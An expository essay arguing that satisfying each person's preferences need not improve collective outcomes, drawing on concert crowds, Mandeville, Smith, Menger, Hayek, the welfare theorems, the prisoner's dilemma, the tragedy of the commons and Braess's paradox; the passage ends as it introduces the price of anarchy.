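# Why giving each person what they want need not make the world better: unintended collective outcomes and the limits of adding up preferences

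## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

When many people each pursue their own wants, the combined result is often one that none of them chose. Grant (2019), in *Economic Analysis of Social Issues*, gives the usual example of a concert crowd, set at a Taylor Swift show in a packed stadium. Everyone is sitting until one fan in the front row stands up. She blocks the view of two or three people behind her, so they stand too and block another six or seven, and soon the whole audience is standing for the rest of the show. Each person stood to see better, but nobody sees better than when everyone was sitting, and they all have tired backs from hours on a concrete floor. If the audience could vote, it would probably choose to sit.

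The concert is one instance of the general claim that giving each person what they want need not make the world better. This means only that improvement isn't guaranteed, so the claim would be true even if giving people what they want made the world better nine times out of ten. One clear counterexample is enough to prove it. Showing that such cases are common, or that they occur where the stakes are high, takes much more evidence.

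### The terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome above another ("want" and "desire" are looser words for the same thing). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to a particular person, so "a fan prefers sitting" does not mean the same as "sitting is better". Suppose a fan at a stadium would most like to stand while everyone else sits, then for everyone to sit, then for everyone to stand, and would least like to sit while everyone else stands. Economists usually assume that such a ranking is complete, meaning it covers every pair of outcomes, and transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real people's preferences sometimes violate both assumptions.

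*Utility* is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. It is *ordinal* if only the order of the numbers counts, and *cardinal* if the size of the gaps counts too. If only the order counts, the fan's four outcomes can be numbered 4, 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 400, 3, 2 and 1. The standard way to measure the gaps is with lotteries. If the fan is indifferent between everyone sitting for certain and a coin toss between her best outcome and everyone standing, the number for everyone sitting must be exactly halfway between the other two. The numbers 4, 3 and 2 still fit, but 400, 3 and 2 don't. As on the Celsius scale, the gaps are meaningful, but the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. The man in the next seat has a scale with its own zero and unit, so nobody can tell from the numbers whether the fan cares more about the view than he does.

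The standing crowd is in *equilibrium*, meaning that no one in it can do better by changing only their own action. A fan who sits down alone gets a view of somebody's jacket. CORE Econ's *Glossary*, part of an online economics textbook, gives the general idea as an outcome that perpetuates itself until some outside force disturbs it. In Grant's telling that force might be a fire marshal who orders everyone to sit. The seated crowd, oddly enough, is not in equilibrium if everybody shares the fan's ranking, since anyone could gain by getting up. (Game theorists will recognise the ranking from the prisoner's dilemma, their standard model of two people whose individually best actions leave both worse off.)

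A fan who gets up also causes an *externality*, an effect of one person's action on others that the person does not have to take into account. In *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, Helbling (2010) points out that such effects are sometimes tiny and become a problem when they are large. One blocked view is a tiny effect, but the misuse of antibiotics, an example from CORE Econ, has larger effects. Patients take antibiotics when another treatment would be better, or stop early to save money once they feel better, and other people are harmed when resistant bacteria spread. Externalities can also be benefits.

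A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, and an outcome that allows no such change is *Pareto efficient*. "Better off" means only that the person prefers the new outcome, as CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* explains, whether or not they end up with more money. If every fan has the ranking above, the move from everyone standing to everyone sitting is a Pareto improvement. If even one fan would rather be on her feet dancing, it is not, even if 50,000 others badly want to sit. Pareto efficiency is also only a weak reason to favor an outcome. CORE Econ gives the example of a distribution of food in which some people have more than enough while others starve. This is Pareto efficient as long as the people with the food enjoy eating it even a little, because feeding the starving would mean taking some of it from them.

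When people disagree, comparing outcomes for the whole group usually takes some form of *preference aggregation*, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or score. Majority voting and adding up utilities are both examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is in effect another, since it trains an AI model towards answers that a learned model predicts human judges will prefer. Social choice theory is the field that studies these rules. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models and results rather than a single theory.

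### Three questions inside the claim

Someone who believes in the guarantee, that the world gets better whenever each person gets what they want, has to take a position on three separate matters:

- What do many uncoordinated actions produce?
- Is there a fact about what people want together, against which the result could be judged?
- Is a satisfied want a good thing in itself?

Giving each person what they want is guaranteed to make the world better only if three conditions hold. Separate choices must reliably lead to outcomes that people prefer, "prefer" must have a meaning for a group as well as for one person, and satisfying people's wants must be what makes an outcome good. If any one of these fails, there is no guarantee, which is enough to show that giving people what they want need not make the world better. But an argument against one condition usually doesn't affect the others.

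Anyone who denies that uncoordinated actions reliably turn out well has to explain how the actions interact. In the concert example, this means explaining why each fan has a reason to stand, why standing spreads and why nobody sits back down. The explanation needs hardly any theory of what a group wants, because in the pure version of the case every fan prefers all sitting to all standing, so there is no disagreement to resolve. It also doesn't cast doubt on the wants themselves. The fans want a good view and healthy backs, and it would be good if they got them.

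Even without a coordination problem, it can be unclear what a group wants. If the stadium had a switch that put any arrangement into effect at once, the fans could still disagree about which to choose. Suppose that of every hundred fans, ninety mildly prefer that everyone sits, by 1 unit of utility each, and ten strongly prefer that everyone stands and dances, by 20 units each. A vote favors sitting, 90 to 10, but adding up the utilities favors dancing, 200 to 90, assuming the units are comparable between people.

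The Pareto test is no help, because either arrangement disappoints someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common ways of handling conflicting preferences. One is to treat every conflict as a tie, but it notes that a small disadvantage on one side can then block a large advantage on the other. The other four are to convert everything to a single scale and add, to go with the majority, to weigh by intuition, or to talk until the preferences themselves move closer together. Anyone who denies that there is a fact about what the crowd wants must argue that nothing singles out one rule as the right one. The arguments for this concern the logic of the rules, and the best known is Arrow's theorem. *Social Choice Theory*, in the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science, describes it as a proof that with more than two alternatives, no rule can turn transitive individual preferences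 into a transitive social preference while respecting four conditions.

If there were no such fact, then wherever people disagree, "better by what people want together" would have no settled meaning, and the guarantee would have no definite content. That alone would not make the outcome worse than some other outcome. The phrase would still have a clear meaning in unanimous cases, such as when everybody in the stadium prefers all sitting to all standing.

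Whether satisfying a want is good in itself is an ethical question that arises even for one person, and no model of crowds or voting rules could settle it. Suppose a fan stays for the last encore because she believes her train leaves at midnight. It leaves at eleven, so she gets what she wanted and spends the night at the station. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three accounts of welfare, based on a person's material conditions, how far her wants are satisfied, and mental states such as happiness. Only the second makes satisfying a want good in itself, and it has difficulty with wants that are misinformed, self-defeating or malevolent. Its defenders usually respond by excluding some wants, or by counting only what a person would prefer if she were fully informed, calm and free of errors in reasoning. By that standard, the fan's real preference was to leave early. Fumagalli's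 *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* argues for theories of this kind, and also mentions a more modest approach that treats preferences only as good indicators of what is good for people who judge their own interests well.

### Why "each" slides into "all"

Inferring that "all are better off" from "each got what they chose" commits the fallacy of composition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes this as the mistake of carrying a property over from the parts to the whole. In its example, every member of a research team may be excellent and the team still poor, because the members can't work together.

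Finocchiaro (2014), in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, finds that the name "fallacy of composition" covers different mistakes. Sometimes people confuse "all" meaning each one with "all" meaning all together, as when they conclude that buses together burn more petrol than cars together because a bus burns more than a car. Sometimes they reason from parts to a whole, as when they conclude that a machine is light because its components are light. In the concert example, the reasoning goes from the members of a group to the group. The same is true of a pasture example he takes from another author, which concludes that all the farmers will gain by grazing their cattle on the common land because one farmer gains by doing so. Shirvani, in *Fallacy of Composition in Economics*, uses an example much like the concert, in which people in a crowded room each climb on a chair.

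In these group cases, the conclusion leaves out a condition that the premise depends on. "I see better if I stand" is true while the others stay as they are. It doesn't follow that we all see better if we all stand, because then the others are standing too.

The same condition is easy to miss in people's choices. Economists often use a method called revealed preference, in which they infer that a person likes X at least as much as Y if she picks X when Y is also available. If a fan stands when everyone around her is standing, she presumably likes that at least as much as sitting while they stand. But she never had the option of having everyone sit, so her choice is no evidence that she likes the outcome the crowd ended up with. To say that she got what she chose is therefore to say much less than that she got what she wanted.

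People probably make this inference mainly because it so often works. Some properties carry over from every part to the whole. The Fallacy Files website gives visibility as an example and invisibility as a counterexample, since visible objects are made of atoms too small to see. Voluntary trade is the most important case here. If two people make an exchange that affects nobody else, and both know what they are getting, then the fact that each chose it supports the conclusion that both are better off. Grant uses trade as an example of individual and collective incentives aligning, and says that they often do.

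Finocchiaro wants arguments from parts to wholes judged case by case, because many that fail as strict deductions still have some inductive strength. He reports one principle from the literature that a property can transfer from the parts to the whole only if the property is absolute rather than relative and the whole has no internal structure. A good view in a stadium meets neither condition, because it is relative to the heads in front and the crowd is structured by who is in front of whom.

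The pattern can arise even within one person. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with an implanted device that causes him pain, controlled by a dial from 0 to 1000. Each week the man may turn the dial up one setting for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. One setting adds a negligible amount of pain, so each week he prefers to take the money. He may get what he wants every week and still end up in such pain that he would gladly give back the whole fortune to return to 0.

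### Unintended and unwanted

Nobody at the concert intended the whole crowd to stand, and nobody apart from the dancers wants it to. But an outcome can be unintended without being unwanted. In what CORE Econ calls an invisible hand game, two farmers, Anil and Bala, each decide whether to grow rice or cassava. In equilibrium, one grows cassava and the other rice, each receives a pay-off of 6, and both prefer this to every other combination. Neither farmer has to aim at the joint result for it to come about.

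An intended outcome can also be bad. A fire marshal who makes everybody sit at a show where the audience came to dance gets what he intended but spoils the show for them. Whether anyone planned an outcome therefore doesn't determine whether it is good. Grant concludes that government intervention may make things worse where private and collective incentives already agree. The economist Thomas Schelling, in a passage that Elwes quotes in a blog post, warned against jumping to conclusions about individual intentions from aggregates, or about aggregates from what one knows of individuals. A standing crowd, for example, may include people who would rather sit.

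There are four relevant views. The first is that uncoordinated action tends to produce a useful *spontaneous order*, a pattern such as money or prices that nobody designed. The second is that it can hold people in a *collective trap*, an equilibrium that all or most of them would exchange for an outcome none can reach alone. The third is that a group has no single set of wants, so there is no neutral measure for ranking outcomes on which its members disagree. The fourth is that, under conditions that can be stated and defended, individual wants can be added up into a total that serves as such a measure. A person can hold the first two views together, believing that grain markets produce useful order and that concerts produce traps. The third and fourth are harder to reconcile, and much of the dispute between them is about whether a unit of one fan's utility can be compared with a unit of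 another's.

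## The view that uncoordinated action produces a useful order

For about three centuries, writers have tried to explain how people who pursue only their own wants can produce something useful together. One of the earliest attempts, Mandeville's satirical poem *The Grumbling Hive* (1705), describes a rich and powerful beehive in which nearly every bee cheats. Lawyers drag out cases for the fees, physicians practice looking grave instead of studying medicine, and even the dirt sold as fertilizer is one quarter stones and mortar. Mandeville writes that "every Part was full of Vice, / Yet the whole Mass a Paradice." Vice makes the hive prosper through spending. Luxury employs a million of the poor, pride employs a million more, and a fickle taste in food, furniture and dress keeps trade moving, so that the poor live better than the rich used to.

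The bees complain about all this cheating until Jove makes them honest. Debtors then pay what they owe, so the lawyers have nothing to do. Locksmiths and jailers leave, nobody commissions buildings, and the population collapses. The few who remain defeat their enemies but lose many thousands of bees, and the survivors fly into a hollow tree.

Mandeville adds that vice is beneficial only when justice restrains it, as a grower prunes and ties a vine, so even his hive needs laws. The bees are also not obviously worse off at the end. They have peace, plenty of plain food and contentment, but they have lost trade, luxury and the respect of other hives. Whether the cheating hive was better depends on which of these things matter. Mandeville later expanded the poem into *The Fable of the Bees*, adding essays and dialogues that treat law, language and markets as things that also developed without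 a plan.

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, applied the idea to government. He wrote that nations stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". For example, the first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson suspected that legendary founders such as Romulus and Lycurgus got the credit for customs already in use. But he didn't think institutions were good just because nobody had planned them. In his account, the first man to follow a leader did not see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which the greedy would use as a pretext to seize his possessions.

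Adam Smith, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), gave the view its most famous phrase while arguing against restrictions on imports. If profits are about equal, a merchant prefers to invest at home, where he can watch his capital and knows the people and the laws. An Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon will even pay to unload and reload part of it at Amsterdam so that he can see it. He also invests in whatever will produce the most value, because his profit depends on it. He intends only his own security and gain, but he is "led by an invisible hand" to raise the value of what the whole country produces. Smith probably did not mean the phrase as the name of a general law, since Wight, in *The Treatment of Smith’s Invisible Hand*, counts only three uses of it in his work, one of them about superstition in early belief systems.

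Smith also hedged the claim, writing that a merchant pursuing his own interest "frequently", but not always, serves society better than when he means to serve it. His reason for the claim was that a person on the spot can judge much better than a statesman which investment will pay.

Smith presented a stranger version of the argument in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. A rich landlord looks over his fields and imagines eating the whole harvest. But his stomach holds no more than a peasant's, so he has to pass the rest on to the people who cook for him, run his palace and make his trinkets. Smith concluded that the necessities of life end up divided nearly as they would be if everyone owned an equal share of the land. He gave no figures for this, and it is hard to believe of any place where landlords feasted during a famine.

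The same chapter describes a poor man's son who wears himself out to become rich and discovers in old age that wealth was no better than the contentment he gave up for it. Smith thought it good that people are deceived in this way, because it keeps them farming, building and inventing. If he was right, ambitious people benefit others by pursuing things that turn out to do little for themselves, so the benefit can't consist in the ambitious people getting what they wanted.

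### How money could arise without an agreement

Smith's merchant does some good as a side effect, but the Austrian economist Carl Menger wanted to explain how self-interest could create a whole institution, money. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), he was puzzled that people trade useful goods for small, seemingly useless metal disks. Plato, Aristotle and the Roman jurists had attributed this to agreement or law. Menger replied that people would surely have remembered such an agreement or law, especially as it must have been made in many places, yet no reliable record of one exists.

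Barter has an obvious difficulty. Suppose A wants something that B owns, B wants something that C owns, and C wants something that A owns. All three could gain, but no two of them can make a trade. Menger's way out starts from a difference between goods and then adds one small choice after another:

1. Some goods are much easier to sell than others at a normal price. An owner of corn can sell almost any quantity at any time with little loss. Someone who has to get rid of astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts by Friday will do badly. Menger calls this property "saleableness".
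2. A man who brings an astronomical instrument to market and wants shoes will probably not find a shoemaker interested in astronomy. If someone offers him cattle for it, he does well to accept, even if he has no use for cattle, because more shoemakers will take cattle.
3. Only a few shrewd traders see this at first. Others notice that these traders do well and copy them, and the practice becomes a habit.
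4. When many people accept a good in order to pass it on, it becomes easier still to sell, so the next trader has even more reason to accept it.
5. The goods that people can sell over the widest area and the longest time win out. Gold and silver did so because people wanted them nearly everywhere, they divide easily, they cost little to carry for their value, and they don't rot.

In Menger's account, money arose without governments, which later perfected it by stamping coins, guaranteeing their weight and fixing legal standards.

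The second step makes the story plausible because the man with the instrument gains by taking the cattle even if nobody follows his example, and he gains more if others do. In the stadium, by contrast, copying wipes out the first fan's gain. A fairly good way to tell whether an unplanned pattern will be useful is to check whether copying adds to the first person's gain or destroys it.

Menger's account is weaker as history. He explains how money could have arisen without an agreement, but his evidence that it did is mostly that no record of an agreement survives, and few records of any kind survive from those periods.

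### Prices and knowledge that nobody holds

Once traders use money, every good can have a price in the same unit. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked what these prices do. He argued that no one has, or could have, complete knowledge of everybody's preferences and all the available resources. That knowledge is scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic for one mind that knew all of this, but Hayek argued that this isn't the problem a society faces.

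Hayek had in mind knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" more than scientific knowledge. A shipper knows which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week. A central office could collect statistics, but it would have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a given decision. So the decision has to go to the person on the spot, though that person knows very little about what is happening elsewhere.

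Hayek's example is tin. Suppose that somewhere in the world a source of tin disappears, or someone discovers a profitable new use for it. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. The manager of a cannery doesn't need to know which happened, only that tin now costs more compared with the alternatives, and might switch to glass jars. The switch raises the demand for glass, so people who use glass also have a reason to economize, and the adjustment spreads to other substitutes for tin and then to the substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly without being ordered to, and perhaps only a handful of them know why it became scarcer.

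Hayek called this a marvel, and said he chose the word to shock readers out of taking it for granted. He claimed only that people move "in the right direction", and that they do so less reliably when prices are slow to change.

The argument is strongest as a comparison between markets and central planning. A planner would need what the shipper and the estate agent know, and however clever or well-meaning she is, she has no good way to get it. But prices reflect only what buyers and sellers have a reason to act on. If a tin smelter poisons a river and nobody can charge its owner for the damage, tin will be too cheap, and canneries all over the world will buy too much of it, even though each is responding sensibly to the price. The price of antibiotics similarly leaves out the harm their use does by spreading resistance.

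### What the first welfare theorem proves

Economists also have a mathematical result that resembles Smith's conclusion, which a small example can illustrate. Dean (2009), in *Competitive Equilibrium and Efficiency in an Exchange Economy*, imagines two hermits on a barren island who own only brandy and figs. Suppose one hermit, Ada, starts with 120 glasses of brandy and the other, Ben, with 240 figs. Both have the tastes from Dean's worked example, so each spends a third of their wealth on brandy and two thirds on figs, whatever the price.

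At a price of 2 figs per glass, Ada's brandy is worth 240 figs, the same as Ben's stock. Each of them wants 40 glasses and 160 figs. That adds up to 80 glasses and 320 figs, which leaves 40 glasses unsold and the island 80 figs short, so brandy is too expensive. At 1 fig per glass, Ada's brandy is worth 120 figs and she wants 40 glasses and 80 figs, while Ben wants 80 glasses and 160 figs. Together they now want exactly what the island has. Ada sells Ben 80 glasses for 80 figs, and both prefer the result to what they started with. No further trade would benefit them both, because each now values one more glass at exactly one fig.

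The first welfare theorem generalizes this to any number of people, goods and firms (Quint 2014, *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs*). In a *competitive equilibrium*, everyone buys the best bundle they can afford at the going prices, firms maximize profit, and supply equals demand for every good. According to the theorem, any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some other way of dividing the brandy and figs would make Ben better off and Ada no worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ben's new bundle must cost more than his old one, since otherwise he would have bought it. Ada's new bundle must cost at least as much as her old one. If it cost less, she could have bought it and spent the change on something slightly better. Write x for the equilibrium bundles, y for the new ones and p for the prices. Then

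p·y(Ada) + p·y(Ben) > p·x(Ada) + p·x(Ben).

But both sides are the cost of the same 120 glasses and 240 figs at the same prices, so they are equal. The supposed improvement therefore can't exist. If there are firms, the extra value would require one of them to make more than its maximum profit, which is also impossible.

The proof is so short because the assumptions do most of the work:

- **Price-taking.** Each person treats prices as fixed. This is reasonable for one wheat farmer among thousands and absurd for two hermits. If Ben noticed that he owned all the figs, he could hold some back to push up their price, and some worthwhile trades would never happen.
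- **Complete markets.** Everything that people care about has a price at which they can trade it. If Ada would pay Ben to cover her losses in a bad fig year but no market for such a promise exists, both miss out.
- **No externalities.** Each person's utility depends only on their own bundle. Suppose Ben can't sleep when Ada drinks. He may then prefer a division in which she drinks less, even if his own bundle costs no more than before, and the first step of the proof fails. (The economist Ronald Coase argued that the two of them might bargain over the noise.)
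- **Nobody is ever fully satisfied.** There is always some slightly different bundle that a person would like better. If Ben had everything he wanted and was sitting on a heap of unwanted figs, giving some to Ada would help her and cost him nothing.

The concert fails the third condition, and also the second, since no one sells the right to stand.

Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem covers only what happens if people reach an equilibrium. Quint points out that there may not be one. Suppose Ada only wants equal amounts of brandy and figs, Ben only wants as much as possible of one or the other, and each starts with one unit of both. Ada won't trade at any positive price, and Ben always wants to. At a price of zero, Ben's demand has no limit, so no price clears the market. The theorem also doesn't cover how people would find the right price, which was Hayek's main interest. He regarded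 this kind of analysis as a useful preliminary that "does not deal with the social process at all". The theorem and the tin example are therefore separate arguments, and a defender of markets who has to give up one can still keep the other.

A more familiar complaint is that an efficient outcome can be terrible for somebody. Suppose the island and the tastes are the same, but Ada starts with three figs and Ben with everything else. The price is still 1 fig per glass, because with these tastes it depends only on the total amounts of each good.

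| | Ada starts with | Ben starts with | Ada ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First island | 120 glasses | 240 figs | 40 glasses, 80 figs | 80 glasses, 160 figs |
| Second island | 3 figs | 120 glasses, 237 figs | 1 glass, 2 figs | 119 glasses, 238 figs |

On the second island, Ada trades one fig for one glass of brandy. Both traders gain, and the result is exactly as efficient as on the first island, even though Ada is likely to starve.

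Defenders of markets can answer with the second welfare theorem. Under further assumptions, mainly about the shape of people's tastes and firms' technology, any Pareto efficient outcome is an equilibrium for some set of starting endowments. Anyone who dislikes the second island can therefore move some of Ben's figs to Ada and let the two trade from there. But trade alone won't make that transfer, and neither theorem determines how many figs to move.

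### Many purposes and no common ranking

Hayek's argument that markets serve people with different ends is stronger than the argument from efficiency. He described society's economic problem as making the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". A planner with a fixed supply of tin has to decide whether canned soup matters more than organ pipes. In a market, when the price of tin rises, the cannery and the organ builder each decide how much to give up in light of their own purposes. They don't need to agree on whether soup or music matters more, or even know that the other exists. Hayek developed this idea in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* in the 1970s, arguing that a market has no single scale of ends and so can serve people who would never agree on one.

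If this view is right, the lack of a shared ranking matters less than it seems. People with opposed religions or politics can trade peacefully for years, whereas they would have to fight or vote over a common plan.

But a market that doesn't rank purposes still gives them different weights. Menger listed the purchasing power of the people who want a good among the things that make it easy to sell. If Ada on the second island longs for figs and Ben mildly likes them, her longing hardly affects the price, because she has only three figs' worth of wealth to spend. Ben's wants count for more even though nobody decided they should, and the lack of a decision won't reassure someone who thinks this is unfair.

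A recent Substack essay, *Preferences don't get aggregated*, takes Hayek's side of this further. If Alice wants pizza for lunch, Bob wants hamburgers and Claire wants tacos, there is no good way to combine these into a group preference. The essay argues that trying to combine them is a mistake, and that a group instead needs its members' plans to be compatible. If a shop has one tomato and several people plan to buy it, each person's plan is an obstacle to the others. When tomatoes become scarce, prices lead some of those people to plan on using something else. Prices can also turn other people's plans into tools. A baker plans to bake bread and exchange it for things she needs, so a cobbler who wants bread can get it by making shoes that fit her plan. On this account, the members of a group construct its preferences by adjusting to each other.

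This describes the baker and the cobbler well, but it is less convincing about lunch. If Alice, Bob and Claire can each buy their own food, they have no group decision to make and prices are enough. If they want to eat together at one restaurant, someone has to change their plan, and the price of tacos doesn't determine who. The stadium has the same difficulty, since a fan can't buy an arrangement of the whole crowd for herself. The tomato example also shows that people's plans can be compatible without everyone being happy. The people who go without have plans that fit perfectly with everyone else's, but some of them may have dropped out only because they were poor.

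### From how a pattern arose to whether it is good

Menger's account of money is what the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called an invisible-hand explanation. Such an explanation shows how a pattern that looks designed came about without anyone designing it. A few years later, Edna Ullmann-Margalit analyzed these explanations and distinguished how a pattern arose from why it persists. Knowing either does not settle whether the pattern is good, since the standing crowd and the segregated neighborhoods that Thomas Schelling modeled also have invisible-hand explanations.

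In the case of money there is some evidence of benefit, but it comes from the individual steps, in which both traders choose the exchange and expect to gain by it. Menger also noticed that people who own no money are at a disadvantage once it exists. A man whose creditors force him to sell a stock of surgical instruments in a hurry may get almost any price for it. (He might well have done no better under barter.)

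Hayek argued that unplanned institutions have survived a process of selection. In 1945 he wrote that people build on habits and institutions that have already "proved successful in their own sphere". His later books, especially *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), developed this idea into a theory of cultural evolution. In this theory, groups follow different rules about property, promises and trade, mostly without knowing why those rules are useful. Groups whose rules work well become richer and larger, and other groups copy or join them. A rule that survives may therefore reflect experience that no living person could put into words, so on this view reformers should hesitate to abolish it just because they can't see its point.

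This argument seems partly right as a reason for caution, but it has several problems as a reason to think the surviving rules are good. One is that a group can succeed in ways that do little for its members. Ferguson's obedient followers may help their leader conquer the neighbors, and the habit of obedience will then spread whether or not the followers live well. Mandeville's bees are content in their hollow tree, but they count as a failure if success is measured by numbers and power.

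Hayek's mechanism is also shakier than Menger's. A trader gains personally by accepting silver, but a person who keeps a burdensome promise may help the group and lose out herself, while cheats within the group can do better than she does. The rule might then erode long before the group's prosperity can spread it. Hayek could reply that people punish cheats, or follow rules out of habit without considering what they lose. Both replies are plausible, but then the rule survives largely because of the punishment or the habit, which needs an explanation of its own.

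A rule's survival is also evidence only that it did better than the alternatives some group actually tried, in the conditions of the time. Hayek wrote in 1945 that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, which is a reason to doubt that a rule that worked for medieval merchants will work now. Rich countries have also had taxes, courts and state coinage for centuries, so if long survival counts in favor of the price system, it also counts in favor of governments that regulate prices.

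Hayek's claim in 1945 was more careful than his later theory. He argued only that nobody had yet designed an alternative to the price system that kept certain things even its critics valued, such as the freedom to choose one's own pursuits and to use one's own knowledge in them. He rejected the suggestion that the system best suited to modern civilization had grown up by some miracle, and wrote that people had stumbled on prices and were still far from having learned to make the best use of them. One can accept all of this and still think that the tin smelter should pay for the damage it does to the river.

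## The view that uncoordinated action can leave everyone worse off

The tin smelter poisons a river used by people who may never buy tin. The fans at the concert harm one another instead, so every one of them pays for what the others do. The prisoner's dilemma is a case of this kind with only two people in it. Police question two suspects separately about a joint crime, and the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives them these prison terms:

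| | B confesses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A confesses** | 10 years each | A goes free, B gets 12 years |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 12 years, B goes free | 2 years each |

If prisoner B confesses, prisoner A gets 10 years by confessing and 12 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A goes free by confessing and gets 2 years by staying silent. Confessing saves A two years whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both confess. But each confession also adds ten years to the other prisoner's sentence, so each serves 10 years instead of the 2 they would have served if both had stayed silent.

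The argument works only if the two choices are independent. If A and B expect to work together again, a confession now may hurt A later, so confessing is no longer clearly better for him. Parfit thinks real two-person dilemmas are rare for this reason. He doubts that even the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union fully qualified as one, since each side could see which weapons the other deployed and respond.

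When many people are involved, their choices are almost automatically independent, because a commuter who switches to the bus doesn't cause thousands of others to follow. Parfit's examples include soldiers who are each safer if they run, though more die if they all do, and fishermen who each gain by catching more until the fish are gone.

"Worse for everyone" here means worse for everyone in the group. Cooperation that helps the group can harm people outside it. The public may be happy that both prisoners confessed. Firms in a cartel face the same dilemma, since each is tempted to undercut the others, and their customers benefit when the firms cut prices.

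### Pastures and public goods

In 1832 the economist William Forster Lloyd asked why the cattle on English common land were so stunted and the ground so bare. His answer, as Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* summarizes it, was that a herdsman who adds an animal to a full pasture gets the whole gain, while all the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing.

Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture. An extra cow is worth $100 to its owner, but it eats grass that the other cows need, which costs the herdsmen $300 in total, or $30 each. The owner is still $70 better off, so he adds the cow. If all ten do this, each gains $100 from his own cow but loses $300 from the ten extra cows, so each ends up $200 worse off.

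The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He noted that an open pasture may work well for centuries as long as war, poaching and disease keep people and animals scarce. In his story, the herdsmen are ruined when the peace and good health they all wanted allow the herds to grow.

The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, applied similar reasoning to things a group has to pay for. He argued, contrary to what many political thinkers had assumed, that rational, self-interested people in a large group won't organize to pursue a common interest unless someone forces them or gives them a separate reason to.

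A flood wall shows why the size of the group matters. Suppose every $100 that a resident contributes buys $500 worth of protection, which all residents share equally. In a hamlet of four, a contributor gets back $125 of the $500, so it pays to contribute even if nobody else does. In a town of a thousand, a contributor gets back only 50 cents, so everyone keeps their money and the town floods. If all had paid, each resident would have received $500 worth of protection for $100.

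According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), either a small group size or "selective incentives" can be enough to make collective action possible. Selective incentives are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes, such as cheap insurance that a union sells only to its members.

Olson's claim is too strong if taken literally. Ostrom notes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that people came to call it the "zero contribution thesis", and actual contributions are often well above zero. People give to public radio and vote in elections they have almost no chance of deciding.

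Olson also thought that even altruists would not contribute if their contributions had no perceptible effect. Parfit argues that this is a mistake, and the flood wall example supports him. A $100 contribution gives each of a thousand residents 50 cents' worth of protection, or $500 worth in total. Someone who cares about the whole town has a good reason to pay, even if no single neighbor would notice the difference.

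### How a free road can slow everyone down

In the pasture example, people damage a shared resource by overusing it. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess found a stranger case, in which having an extra option makes people worse off. The usual textbook version comes from Easley and Kleinberg's *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (2012).

Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from A to B, through either C or D. The roads from A to C and from D to B are narrow, and each takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it. The roads from C to B and from A to D are wide and take 45 minutes however many cars use them. The drivers split evenly, so everyone spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, 65 minutes in all. Nobody can gain by switching, since the other route would then have 2,001 cars on its narrow road.

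The city now opens a link from C to D that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it goes from A to C in 20 minutes, crosses, and goes from D to B in another 20. She arrives in 40 minutes instead of 65, and other drivers copy her. Each driver who does this slows down the narrow roads, but even with all 4,000 cars a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, which is still faster than a wide one. So everyone ends up driving on both narrow roads, which takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes.

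HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from a mathematics lab in Heidelberg, calculates what happens when one driver goes back to an old route after a new link opens. He needs 40 minutes on the narrow road and 45 on the wide one, and the total of 85 is longer than if he had kept using the link. No driver can therefore gain by switching back alone, even though all of them would be better off if the link had never opened.

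The reason is the same as for the prisoners. A driver who takes a crowded narrow road instead of a wide one saves herself 5 minutes, but she adds a hundredth of a minute to the trip of each of the 3,999 other drivers on it, or about 40 minutes in total.

Closing the link would bring everyone back to 65 minutes, but a planner who could assign routes would do slightly better by letting a few drivers use it. If 500 drivers use the link and 1,750 take each old route, each narrow road carries 2,250 cars and takes 22.5 minutes. The 500 arrive in 45 minutes, everyone else takes 67.5, and the average is about 64.7. Compared with before the link was built, the 500 each save 20 minutes, while the other 3,500 each lose 2.5. If the drivers took turns, each using the link one day in eight, all of them would gain a little over time.

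Braess's example shows that a new road can make traffic worse, not that it usually does. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) notes that the effect arises only when drivers choose their routes independently. *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* shows that when drivers each take the route that is best for them, the result can be worse for all of them than some alternative only if the network contains one of a few simple patterns.

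### How much worse it can get

The *price of anarchy* measures how much a group loses by acting without coordination. For traffic, it is the total travel time in equilibrium divided by the lowest total that any assignment of routes could achieve. If several equilibria have different totals, the calculation uses the highest. A ratio of 1 means that drivers who choose their own routes do as well overall as a perfect planner could.

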